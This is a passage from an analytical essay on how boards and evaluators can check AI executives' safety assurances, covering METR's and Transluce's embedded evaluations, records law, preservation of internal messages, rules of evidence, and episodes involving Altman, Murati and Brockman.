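The shortfall does not show that Altman was insincere in September. He may have meant the pledge and then accepted objections from his lawyers or security staff. Or he may have announced it to match Anthropic, without much thought about what it would require. OpenAI's internal discussions between 12 September and 16 November would help to distinguish these explanations, but evaluators without access to Slack will not see those held on it.

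Under Transluce's terms, the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee will therefore have at least one account of OpenAI's safety tests that management has not edited. OpenAI still decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The SSC could read that list first and ask management about each refusal.

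### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, was longer and less restricted. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its models, so most of the work took place before that arrangement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

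The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Anthropic had already published some figures. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic conceded that counting lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR instead measured how quickly the models were improving, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

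METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

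METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of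 bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be METR's most worrying finding, and readers have to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how it improves its models would help its competitors. That concern doesn't apply to directors and trustees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request information relevant to its purpose, so a trustee could ask for the unredacted report. Anthropic could also show the same evidence to a second group of evaluators and let them publish whether they agree with METR.

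Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion. A director should ask who made the decision and why, and should request the figures, though the decision does not show that they were bad. Outsiders could not establish how much compute OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, but an evaluator with access to the allocation records could settle such a question in a few days.

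### A public claim and its private version

METR's access also let it check one of Anthropic's public claims. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

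The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was defensible as a statement of what the company believed, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and the company's doubts about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

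Anthropic deserves some credit for the discovery, since it gave METR the private report and let METR publish the disagreement. A company determined to mislead people would probably have done neither. But the episode suggests that directors should ask for the private version of any public safety claim and look for doubts that the public version leaves out.

### Amodei's call to slow down

According to Brinsa, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors, and he urged all the leading companies to slow down. Two months later METR found that his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which could easily lead readers to conclude that he did not mean what he said.

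The dates weaken that conclusion. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period before it, and Amodei made his appeal near the end of the later period, when most of the acceleration had already happened. METR's finding supports his claim that AI was speeding up AI research, but it cannot show how Anthropic responded to his appeal. Someone would have to repeat the measurement in 2027 to find that out.

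Amodei also wanted others to slow down. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would change who was in the lead without achieving anything wider. Leaders can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone without contradicting themselves.

A small example shows why his conduct reveals so little. Suppose a leader with one rival values the possible outcomes as follows: 10 if both companies slow down, 7 if only the rival does, 4 if neither does, and 0 if only his own company does. He sincerely prefers a joint slowdown to winning. If he thinks the rival has a 20% chance of slowing down, then slowing down is worth 2 to him on average and racing is worth 4.6, so he races. He would slow down only if he put the chance above about 57%.

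Now suppose another leader gives the same speeches but would rather win, and values racing ahead of a slower rival at 12. He will race whatever the rival does. As long as both leaders expect the rival to keep racing, both race, and nobody can tell from their companies' pace which one is sincere. They would act differently only if the rival were likely to slow down. At a 90% chance of that, only the sincere leader would slow down too.

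Critics can dispute the assumption that slowing down alone achieves nothing. A leading company that stopped might persuade governments to act or give its competitors' employees a reason to demand that their own companies stop. If the sincere leader valued slowing down alone at 3 rather than 0, he should slow down once the chance that his rival will follow exceeds 25%. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic depends on whether pausing alone would achieve anything, and someone can believe in good faith that it wouldn't.

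The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Tom's Hardware remarked that a verifiable slowdown by Anthropic's rivals was "obviously not going to happen". If so, Anthropic's promise would never require it to do anything. A director could make the condition more specific by asking Amodei which companies would have to slow down and by how much, what evidence he would accept, and what Anthropic would do within 30 days of receiving it.

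She can also look at whether Anthropic is making a joint slowdown easier. Rivals are more likely to slow down if they can check that Anthropic is doing so. Anthropic helped with that by letting METR measure its pace and publish the result, and it accepted some embarrassment in doing so. Dropping the compute check did not help, because a company could use that kind of check to prove it was keeping an agreement to slow down. The redactions are harder to interpret, because a leader might withhold useful techniques from other developers either to slow the industry or to protect his company's lead.

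### What evaluators do not assess

Embedded evaluators test systems, such as the monitors meant to catch a misbehaving agent, and examine procedures, including whether anyone reviews the monitors' alerts. They also check factual claims against the company's data. They do not assess whether an executive is honest, and none of the agreements described here includes that task.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, made in a February report, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had emerged since, but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

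METR could tell from the responses that the count was wrong. The error favoured Anthropic's argument, which might make a reader suspicious, but people often miscount survey answers. To find out whether the error was deliberate, METR would have needed to know who prepared the summary, whether that person had noticed the blank answer, and what they had told colleagues about it. Those questions concern a person's state of mind, and an evaluator hired to examine a risk report has no particular reason to ask them.

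Evaluators could still help a board judge an executive's reliability. If they check 20 of his statements and find 18 true and complete, the directors have some evidence of how far to rely on the next one. The evaluators should choose the statements themselves or draw them at random, because the executive would pick the ones he was sure of. They would also need to examine the two failures. An executive who was wrong about a technical detail may have trusted his engineers, while one who described a failed test as a success may have seen the result. The messages he received before he spoke would help show whether he knew his statement was wrong.

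## Obtaining and preserving internal messages

A director who doubts an executive's assurance can ask to see the messages the executive received before giving it. Reporters, stockholders and the public have to wait for somebody to hand over such messages, and directors may also see only those a colleague has selected. Who selects the messages partly determines what they seem to prove.

### An insider's dossier

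In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever was discussing Sam Altman's conduct with OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, when he was asked for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He described this on 1 October 2025 in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) for Elon Musk's lawsuit. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, though it might have come from all three.

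Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever compiled Slack messages and personnel documents and explained what he thought they showed. Some of the images were phone photographs, apparently because OpenAI might have noticed someone copying files on a company device. He sent the resulting memo to the three directors as disappearing messages. One recipient remembered him as "terrified". Sutskever testified that he feared leaks, and that he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

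Published accounts differ on how long the memos were. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer referred to a 52-page memo, which was only the one about Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who read the memos, wrote of "some seventy pages" in the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an article they discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Their count seems to include Sutskever's other memo, about Greg Brockman, which would then be about 18 pages long. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and the lawyer and the reporters may have counted attachments differently.

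Murati chose which messages to pass on, and Sutskever, who already believed that the board should dismiss Altman, chose which of them to use. Murati has said that everything she shared was accurate. That may well be true, but accurate screenshots can still leave out the rest of a conversation. The memo contained no reply from Altman, who has since denied trying to deceive the board, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it described. Directors who receive a memo like this should ask for the full threads, including anything that makes the executive look better.

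### Discovery in a lawsuit

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. One side's lawyers write the requests, and the other side's lawyers decide which documents match them and withhold confidential legal advice. A judge settles disputes. Discovery usually produces a more balanced collection than an insider's dossier because no single insider controls the selection and both sides can look for messages that help them.

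Legal discovery can still miss a document that nobody requests. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer complained that he had never received the Brockman memo. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about it and had not asked for it. Musk's lawyer disagreed and said he would take the matter to the court.

The legal claims also limit what lawyers look for. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so a message about a skipped safety test mattered only if it was relevant to that question. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about how the board had reached its decision were irrelevant.

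The public sees less than the lawyers do, because courts often let companies keep documents confidential and each side shows the court the documents that help its case. One public excerpt of Sutskever's deposition jumps from page 132 to page 166, and later from page 169 to page 300. OpenAI's lawyer noted for the record that Musk's team had highlighted passages in the exhibits it showed the witness. Before relying on a striking email in a court filing, it helps to check whether the other side filed the rest of the exchange.

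Discovery can reach a company's critics too. In 2025 OpenAI sent Nathan Calvin of Encode a subpoena demanding all his private communications about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said its subpoenas were a standard part of the legal process and that it was looking for evidence that Musk was secretly funding its critics. Calvin said that Encode had taken no money from Musk and that OpenAI could simply have asked him. Employees who see this may be less willing to write to outsiders about safety.

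### Regulators' demands

A regulator can demand messages before anyone files a lawsuit. When California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it, his staff chose what to ask for, and OpenAI's lawyers would normally have run the searches. A badly worded demand can therefore miss a relevant chat even if the company complies fully.

The public may never see the messages if the regulator closes an investigation without suing. If it sues, its complaint will quote the messages that support its case. The complaint therefore helps show which records exist, but readers should wait for the company's answer before deciding what the records show.

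### What stockholders can inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect a company's books and records. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explained that the statute did not clearly define those words until 2025. Before then, courts generally gave stockholders minutes and other formal board papers, and sometimes emails. Most notably, in *KT4 Partners* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to inspect emails at the software company Palantir because the company had done some of its corporate business informally. Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) notes that informal materials were the exception even under the old law.

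On 25 March 2025 Delaware's governor signed amendments that limit most requests to nine categories of record. The most useful for checking an assurance are board and committee minutes, and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might include the emails in which directors made a decision.

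To get other emails and chats, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records*. This is hard to prove for a message the stockholder has never seen.

In August 2026, a magistrate of the Court of Chancery ordered World Class Health to give a stockholder, Thomas Keesling, minutes, board materials and financial records, but refused his request for emails and text messages (*Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Mitchell, 2026). Keesling wanted to investigate possible mismanagement at the company, whose chief executive was also its only director. Where certain formal records did not exist, the company had to certify that. Keesling had signed a standard stock option agreement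 that waived his inspection rights, but the magistrate did not enforce the waiver because Keesling had no lawyer, had not negotiated the term and did not knowingly give up the right. Employees of AI companies who hold shares may have signed similar agreements.

A company that ignores a lawsuit over its records can be ordered to hand over much more. *Report Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment* (Wright, 2025) awarded a former chief executive nearly all the records he had requested from Unation, an events company that had failed to defend itself.

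Suppose that today a chief executive told the board of OpenAI's business that a safety panel had approved a new model. A stockholder with a proper purpose could probably see the minutes of that meeting. She might not get the slides if the directors took no action, and she would be unlikely to get the executive's chats with the panel. She probably could not get the SSC's minutes either, because the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit. The new rules may also give managers a reason to keep bad news out of directors' papers, since those are among the few documents a stockholder can obtain. The amendments did not reduce directors' broader right to inspect records.

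Both the company and the stockholder can be selective. The company can redact anything not specifically related to the stockholder's purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observed that companies worry stockholders will quote damaging passages and ignore others that contradict them. A company can now insist that all the records be treated as part of any complaint based on them, so that the judge can read passages the stockholder omitted.

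Press reports can help a stockholder obtain internal company records. In a case about Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court held 3–2 that a court could consider news stories based on confidential sources, as well as evidence that emerged after the stockholder's request. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* (2026) describes the decision as allowing some flexibility while leaving the existing doctrine in place.

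### Leaks and Amodei's notes

For years at OpenAI, Dario Amodei kept detailed notes on Altman and Brockman under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI", with the subheading "Private: Do Not Share". The notes are part of a collection of more than 200 pages of documents related to him, along with internal emails and memos. Colleagues passed the collection around Silicon Valley before the New Yorker disclosed it in April 2026. It is not publicly known who gave it to the reporters or whether Amodei agreed.

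One entry describes a meeting at which Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. According to the notes, Daniela called in the executive, who denied saying it. A person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the claim. Altman told the New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

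Amodei did not write all of the notes at the time of the events they describe. He wrote that a pitch Altman gave in January 2018 was "in retrospect" one of many red flags he should have taken more seriously. He must have written this after his opinion of Altman had changed. Anyone using the notes as evidence would want the original files, because their editing history could show which entries he wrote at the time and which he added or revised later.

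The material also went through several rounds of selection. Amodei decided what to record, somebody assembled the wider collection, and the reporters quoted a small part of it. They reduced the risk of a skewed account by interviewing more than a hundred people and printing denials, but readers cannot see the unquoted pages. Amodei's notes may include times when Altman kept his word, which the reporters may have left out because they were less interesting.

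A leaker usually wants something, and that may have been true of whoever gave Semafor the Slack messages about Brockman's donations. Intermediaries connected to Musk, a rival of Altman's, have circulated dozens of pages of research attacking Altman. The New Yorker's reporters spent months investigating one persistent allegation about Altman and found no evidence for it. A safety board that receives a leaked document should find out where it came from and compare it with the company's own copy.

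### The duty to preserve

All these routes depend on the messages still existing. Under American law, a company has to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It normally issues a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting those records.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what federal judges can do when a party loses electronic records. The judge first decides whether the party had a duty to keep the records and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and then whether other discovery can restore or replace what is missing. If it can, the rule provides no penalty.

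If the information is gone and the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as allowing evidence about the deletion at trial. The most severe penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge can presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, tell a jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party that lost them.

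Sutskever's disappearing messages could have been a problem under this rule, because a court might have thought a lawsuit foreseeable by the time directors were considering whether to dismiss the chief executive. But neither memo was lost. Musk's lawyers had the one about Altman by October 2025, and Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the one about Brockman. Sutskever said he used disappearing messages because he feared leaks, which is different from wanting to keep evidence from a court.

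### Google's deleted chats

The best-known recent findings about deleted chats concern Google. The US Justice Department explained in a motion that Google's internal chat system kept conversations for at least 30 days if their "history" was on, but permanently deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. Google had made "off" the default for many chats, including every conversation between two people. Switching history on partway through a conversation did not save the earlier messages. Google knew it was facing litigation, but it left employees under a legal hold to decide for themselves which chats to save.

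In 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's Android app store, found that Google had fallen "strikingly short" of its duties to preserve employee chats. Google told Fox Business that it had worked conscientiously and produced over 3 million documents, including thousands of chats (*Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*). Donato later held that Google's failure to preserve evidence was intentional and told the jury that it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

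Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google over its search business in August 2024, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, he imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without presuming anything about Google's chats. Similarly, in a case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema said Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions but did not need them to decide the case, according to *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*.

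Google lost three major cases, but in two of them it received no separate penalty for deleting chats. In 2025, advertisers and publishers asked a New York court to sanction Google over the deleted chats. Google replied that they had not shown it hid anything among the "mountains" of records it had provided (Sawicki, 2025, *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*).

Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance to settle a lawsuit that stockholders brought against its directors and officers over the company's alleged monopolies. Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet to Pour $500 Million Into Sweeping Internal Reforms* reports that the reforms include preserving communications that were "previously ephemeral". Radical Compliance's *Google Promises Compliance Overhaul* (2025) quotes a passage in the settlement stating that every court to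 try an antitrust case against Google had criticised its record-keeping. The court will continue to supervise the reforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

### What missing messages show

A judge who presumes that deleted messages were damaging does so partly to stop a party from gaining by destroying evidence, without having discovered what the messages said. A director who only wants to know what happened should instead ask how likely it is that the messages would be missing if the executive had nothing to hide.

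Suppose a chat between the chief executive and the head of product from the day before a launch is missing. If the company automatically deletes every chat after 24 hours, the chat would be gone regardless of what they said, so an investigator can't infer anything about the conversation from its absence. The investigator should instead ask who chose that setting and why.

Now suppose the company keeps chats by default and the chief executive turned this off for one conversation. Imagine that executives with nothing to hide do this in 10% of sensitive conversations, perhaps to discuss someone's health, and that those who are hiding something do it in 40%. If the director previously saw a 20% chance that he was hiding something, she should now put it at 50%. That justifies looking further, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing him.

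She may be able to recover what was said. The head of product might have a copy on her phone, and server logs may show when the two exchanged messages and how many they sent. Either of them may have described the conversation to someone else that day. If they both say it was about a colleague's illness and the calendar shows that the colleague went on leave the next morning, the gap no longer looks suspicious.

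The company also shouldn't benefit from missing messages. If an executive used a system that would have deleted warnings about a model, his statement that there is no record of any means little. In the advertising case, the government asked the court to stop Google from arguing that the scarcity of evidence showed that no more had existed. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* lists other remedies the government sought, including limits on testimony favorable to Google from witnesses who had taken part in the deletion.

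### Writing for an audience

Companies have ordinary reasons for deleting chats. Old messages cost money to store and search, they contain personal information, and thieves can steal them. Google compared chats with phone calls, which most companies do not record. But employees who know that some channels keep messages and others delete them will choose which to use with that in mind.

Google trained its staff to "communicate with care". According to 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence*, the instructions included addressing an email to a lawyer, marking it as privileged and asking the lawyer a question. Privilege normally lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice from its opponents in court. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails privileged just to show that they were confidential.

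People who expect strangers to read their messages may also write reassuring ones. An executive who tells a colleague on the phone to hurry a launch can follow up with an email saying that safety comes first. The email would be an authentic document, but there would be no record of what was said on the phone.

This makes it risky to compare an executive's messages from different periods. In 2017 OpenAI's founders probably did not expect a jury to read their emails, but its executives have had good reason to expect it since Musk sued in 2024. If their recent messages look more responsible than their old ones, the executives may have become more responsible or just more careful about what they write. For the same reason, a private message from 2017 that shows concern about safety is better evidence of good faith than a similar one from 2026.

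### A preservation checklist for a board

1. List every channel that executives and safety staff use to discuss releases, incidents and tests, including personal phones. Turn off automatic deletion for those discussions, or move them to a channel that keeps them.
2. Keep these records for at least five years, to match SB 53's rule for safety documents. Other messages can have a shorter limit.
3. If someone makes a safety decision in a call or meeting, have them write it down and send it to the participants the same day.
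4. Decide what triggers a legal hold. A serious incident, a threatened lawsuit, the dismissal of a safety employee and a director's written doubts about an executive should all count. Let the safety board's chair start a hold without the chief executive's permission.
5. During a hold, have the IT department stop deletion centrally, and copy the relevant phones promptly. Do not leave each employee to decide what matters.
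6. Save whole conversations in their original form, with dates and participants. If a screenshot is all there is, record who took it, when and from which device.
7. Give directors accounts that management cannot read or erase, and a secure place where employees can leave documents for them. Ban disappearing messages for board business.
8. Reserve privilege labels for real requests for legal advice.
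9. Twice a year, ask an outside specialist to retrieve ten old safety discussions chosen at random, and report to the board how many are complete.

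## What a single message proves and what it leaves open

Even with a complete conversation, a director has to decide how much each message proves. Suppose a product manager wrote to a colleague, "The CEO says legal is fine with the launch." This is good evidence that the manager believed the CEO had said so, weaker evidence that the CEO did say so, and weaker still that the lawyers had agreed. It is almost no evidence of whether the CEO believed that they had.

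### Seven questions for any message

1. Is it genuine, and is the copy exact? Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published a 2017 email in which Sutskever described a commitment he had nearly made. In one version he was considering it "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to recruit colleagues away. In the other the words are "even the non-solicit agreement", as if that promise were part of the commitment. Only the original can settle which he wrote.
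2. Who wrote it? An assistant, a lawyer or an AI system may have drafted a message that went out under an executive's name.
3. Did the writer know the matter at first hand, or was he repeating what somebody told him?
4. When did he write it? A note from the same afternoon is usually better than one from the following year, when he knows how things turned out and may have taken a side.
5. Whom did he expect to read it? People are often franker with a friend than with their boss.
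6. What was he trying to do? He may have wanted to inform someone, win an argument, calm a colleague down or create a record he could point to later.
7. What came before and after it? "Yes" means nothing without the question, and the writer may have corrected himself an hour later.

A message that does badly on one of these can still be useful. Suppose a model failed a test, but an engineer mistakenly told an executive by email that it had passed, and the executive told the board the same thing later that day. The email is strong evidence that the executive spoke in good faith, even though it is worthless as evidence about the model.

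### How American courts handle the same problems

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, deal with most of these questions. A board does not have to follow them, but they are a useful guide to what can go wrong with a document.

Whoever offers a message as evidence must first authenticate it, by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. This standard is easy to meet. A colleague who received the message can vouch for it, or details that only the sender would have known can help show who wrote it. A technician can also certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

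Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Whether a message is hearsay depends on what it is offered to prove. If an engineer wrote to the chief executive that a model had failed its test, the message is hearsay when used to prove that the model failed, but not when used to prove that the chief executive had been warned.

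A party to a lawsuit cannot use the hearsay rule to keep out its own words when its opponent offers them. At the 2026 trial, Altman recalled asking Musk who would inherit control of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman's recollection of the answer, "maybe I should pass it to my children." OpenAI could use the remark because Musk was its opponent. Musk could not have used the same rule to introduce his own favorable past remarks.

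When a company is the party, the rule also covers what its employees wrote about their work while they had the job. The writer does not need to have known the facts. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf centre kept a wolf at his home. After a small boy was hurt there, the employee left his boss a note saying the wolf had bitten a child, although he had not seen it happen. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard the note as evidence against both the employee and the centre. The minutes of a board meeting about the incident could be used as evidence against the centre, but not against the employee, because he had taken no part in the meeting.

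Another exception covers what a person wants, plans or feels at the moment of writing. Under it, a court can admit "I want to launch in March" as evidence of the writer's wish, but not "the panel approved it last week" as proof of the approval. A written plan can also help show what the writer did next. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), insurers argued that a body buried as John Hillmon's was that of a man named Walters. Walters had written home that he intended to travel with Hillmon, and the Supreme Court held that jurors could treat his letters as evidence that he went.

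Business records have their own exception to the hearsay rule. It applies if someone who knew the facts, or someone they informed, made the record at about the time of the event, and if the business regularly kept such records. Routine records are more reliable because other people depend on them and the writer has no special reason to slant them. A review panel's log of approvals would probably qualify, but a casual chat or a one-off memo arguing for a dismissal usually would not.

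Under the rule of completeness, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist on adding any other part, or a separate statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Since December 2023, this has applied even if the addition would otherwise be hearsay.

These rules mostly decide what a jury may hear, and a message can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. In particular, the rule on a party's own words lets in a good deal of office gossip. A board, like a jury, has to decide how much of a message to believe.

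### The GPT-4 Turbo exchange

In 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. She asked Jason Kwon, then general counsel, about this on Slack. He replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

Murati described the episode in a video deposition that the court in Musk's lawsuit played on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, but it appears to be an automated digest of press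 coverage and is a weak source for this point.

The evidence that Altman made the statement is mainly Murati's account. She heard it herself and asked Kwon about it at the time, which she is unlikely to have done if nobody had told her anything. Kwon's reply adds little evidence that Altman said it, because Kwon knew of the statement only through her.

Kwon is the better witness on whether the statement was true. He ran the legal department and was writing about its advice. He wrote before the board dismissed Altman and before Musk sued, so he had no lawsuit to think about. He was also contradicting his own chief executive, which employees do not usually do without a reason. Another lawyer in his department could have cleared the model without telling him, but that is not very likely for a decision to skip a safety review.

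Suppose a director starts out thinking it equally likely that the lawyers had or had not cleared the model. If they had, there is perhaps a 5% chance that Kwon would have forgotten and replied as he did. If they had not, the chance of that reply might be 85%. After reading it, she should put the chance that the lawyers had cleared the model at about 6%. The reply is much less useful for working out what Altman believed.

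Now suppose she accepts that the statement was false and thinks it equally likely that Altman invented it and that he misunderstood a conversation. Kwon would probably have been confused either way. If the chance of confusion is 90% after an invention and 80% after a misunderstanding, his confused reply should raise her estimate that Altman invented the statement only from 50% to 53%. The word "impression" even suggests that Kwon assumed a misunderstanding, though he may have chosen it to be polite about his boss.

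Murati's testimony does not establish that Altman lied. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, described it as testimony that he had, and Murati may have meant that. But someone who is not "telling the truth" may be lying or mistaken, and the question she was asked did not distinguish between the two. She could compare what Altman and Kwon had told her, but she could not observe what Altman thought Kwon had said.

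A director trying to settle the matter should look for any messages Altman exchanged with the lawyers before he spoke to Murati. If Kwon had written that Turbo was a minor update and would probably need only a light review, Altman might have misread him. But Altman's statement would be hard to explain as a mistake if Kwon had written that the model must go to the safety board. Altman's reaction when he learned of Kwon's answer would also help, because an honest person who has passed on wrong legal advice usually wants to know how it happened.

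An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal". That is a fair description of the immediate consequences if the model did go through the safety board. But the comment doesn't contradict what Kwon wrote, and the episode matters to a board mostly because directors also rely on the chief executive to tell them what the lawyers and the safety panel have decided.

Murati has her own interests. She supplied material for the case against Altman, became interim chief executive when the board dismissed him, then signed the letter calling for his return, and now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Field (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the messages she had kept "mostly confuse her own story". These are reasons to be careful with her broader testimony, such as her answer of "not always" when a lawyer asked if Altman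 had been candid with her. They matter less for her account of GPT-4 Turbo, because Kwon's reply supports her on the most important point and does not depend on her memory or motives.

### Brockman's diary

Greg Brockman kept private notes in 2017, and Musk's lawyers obtained them through discovery. The most disputed entries date from 6 November, some weeks after Musk and OpenAI's other founders failed to agree on a for-profit company. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." The founders used "b-corp" to mean a business with a public purpose. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

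Musk's lawyers read these lines as a confession. In their account, the founders had secretly decided to build a business while Musk was still paying for a charity, and Brockman knew this was dishonest.

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to end the case before trial. She refused, and wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reproduced the passage and pointed out that other readings are possible, some of them perhaps innocent. At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could side with the person suing, so her remark was not a finding about Brockman. Her summary also left out a condition in his notes. She wrote that claiming to be committed would be "a lie", whereas Brockman wrote that it would turn out to have been one if they formed a B-corp three months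 later.

OpenAI complained that Musk had cherry-picked the diary, and published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the line after the one about a lie, Brockman planned what he would say to Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". This makes him look more like a man avoiding a promise he might break than one planning to deceive.

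OpenAI also argues that "committed" had a particular meaning that autumn. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, had said in early October that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit. Musk's terms were two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. On this account, Brockman worried about accepting these terms and then going back on them, and he never accepted them. The explanation fits the entry, but OpenAI wrote it eight years later, during a lawsuit. An October 2017 message from Zilis setting out the terms would be better evidence.

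The cuts in Musk's filing are easier to judge. His lawyers wrote that in September 2017 he had insisted on OpenAI remaining "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the notes of that call, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a B-corp or an ordinary company. He did add that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. Even so, the shortened quotation gives a misleading idea of what he was asking for. (Brockman took these notes too, so they record what he heard Musk say.)

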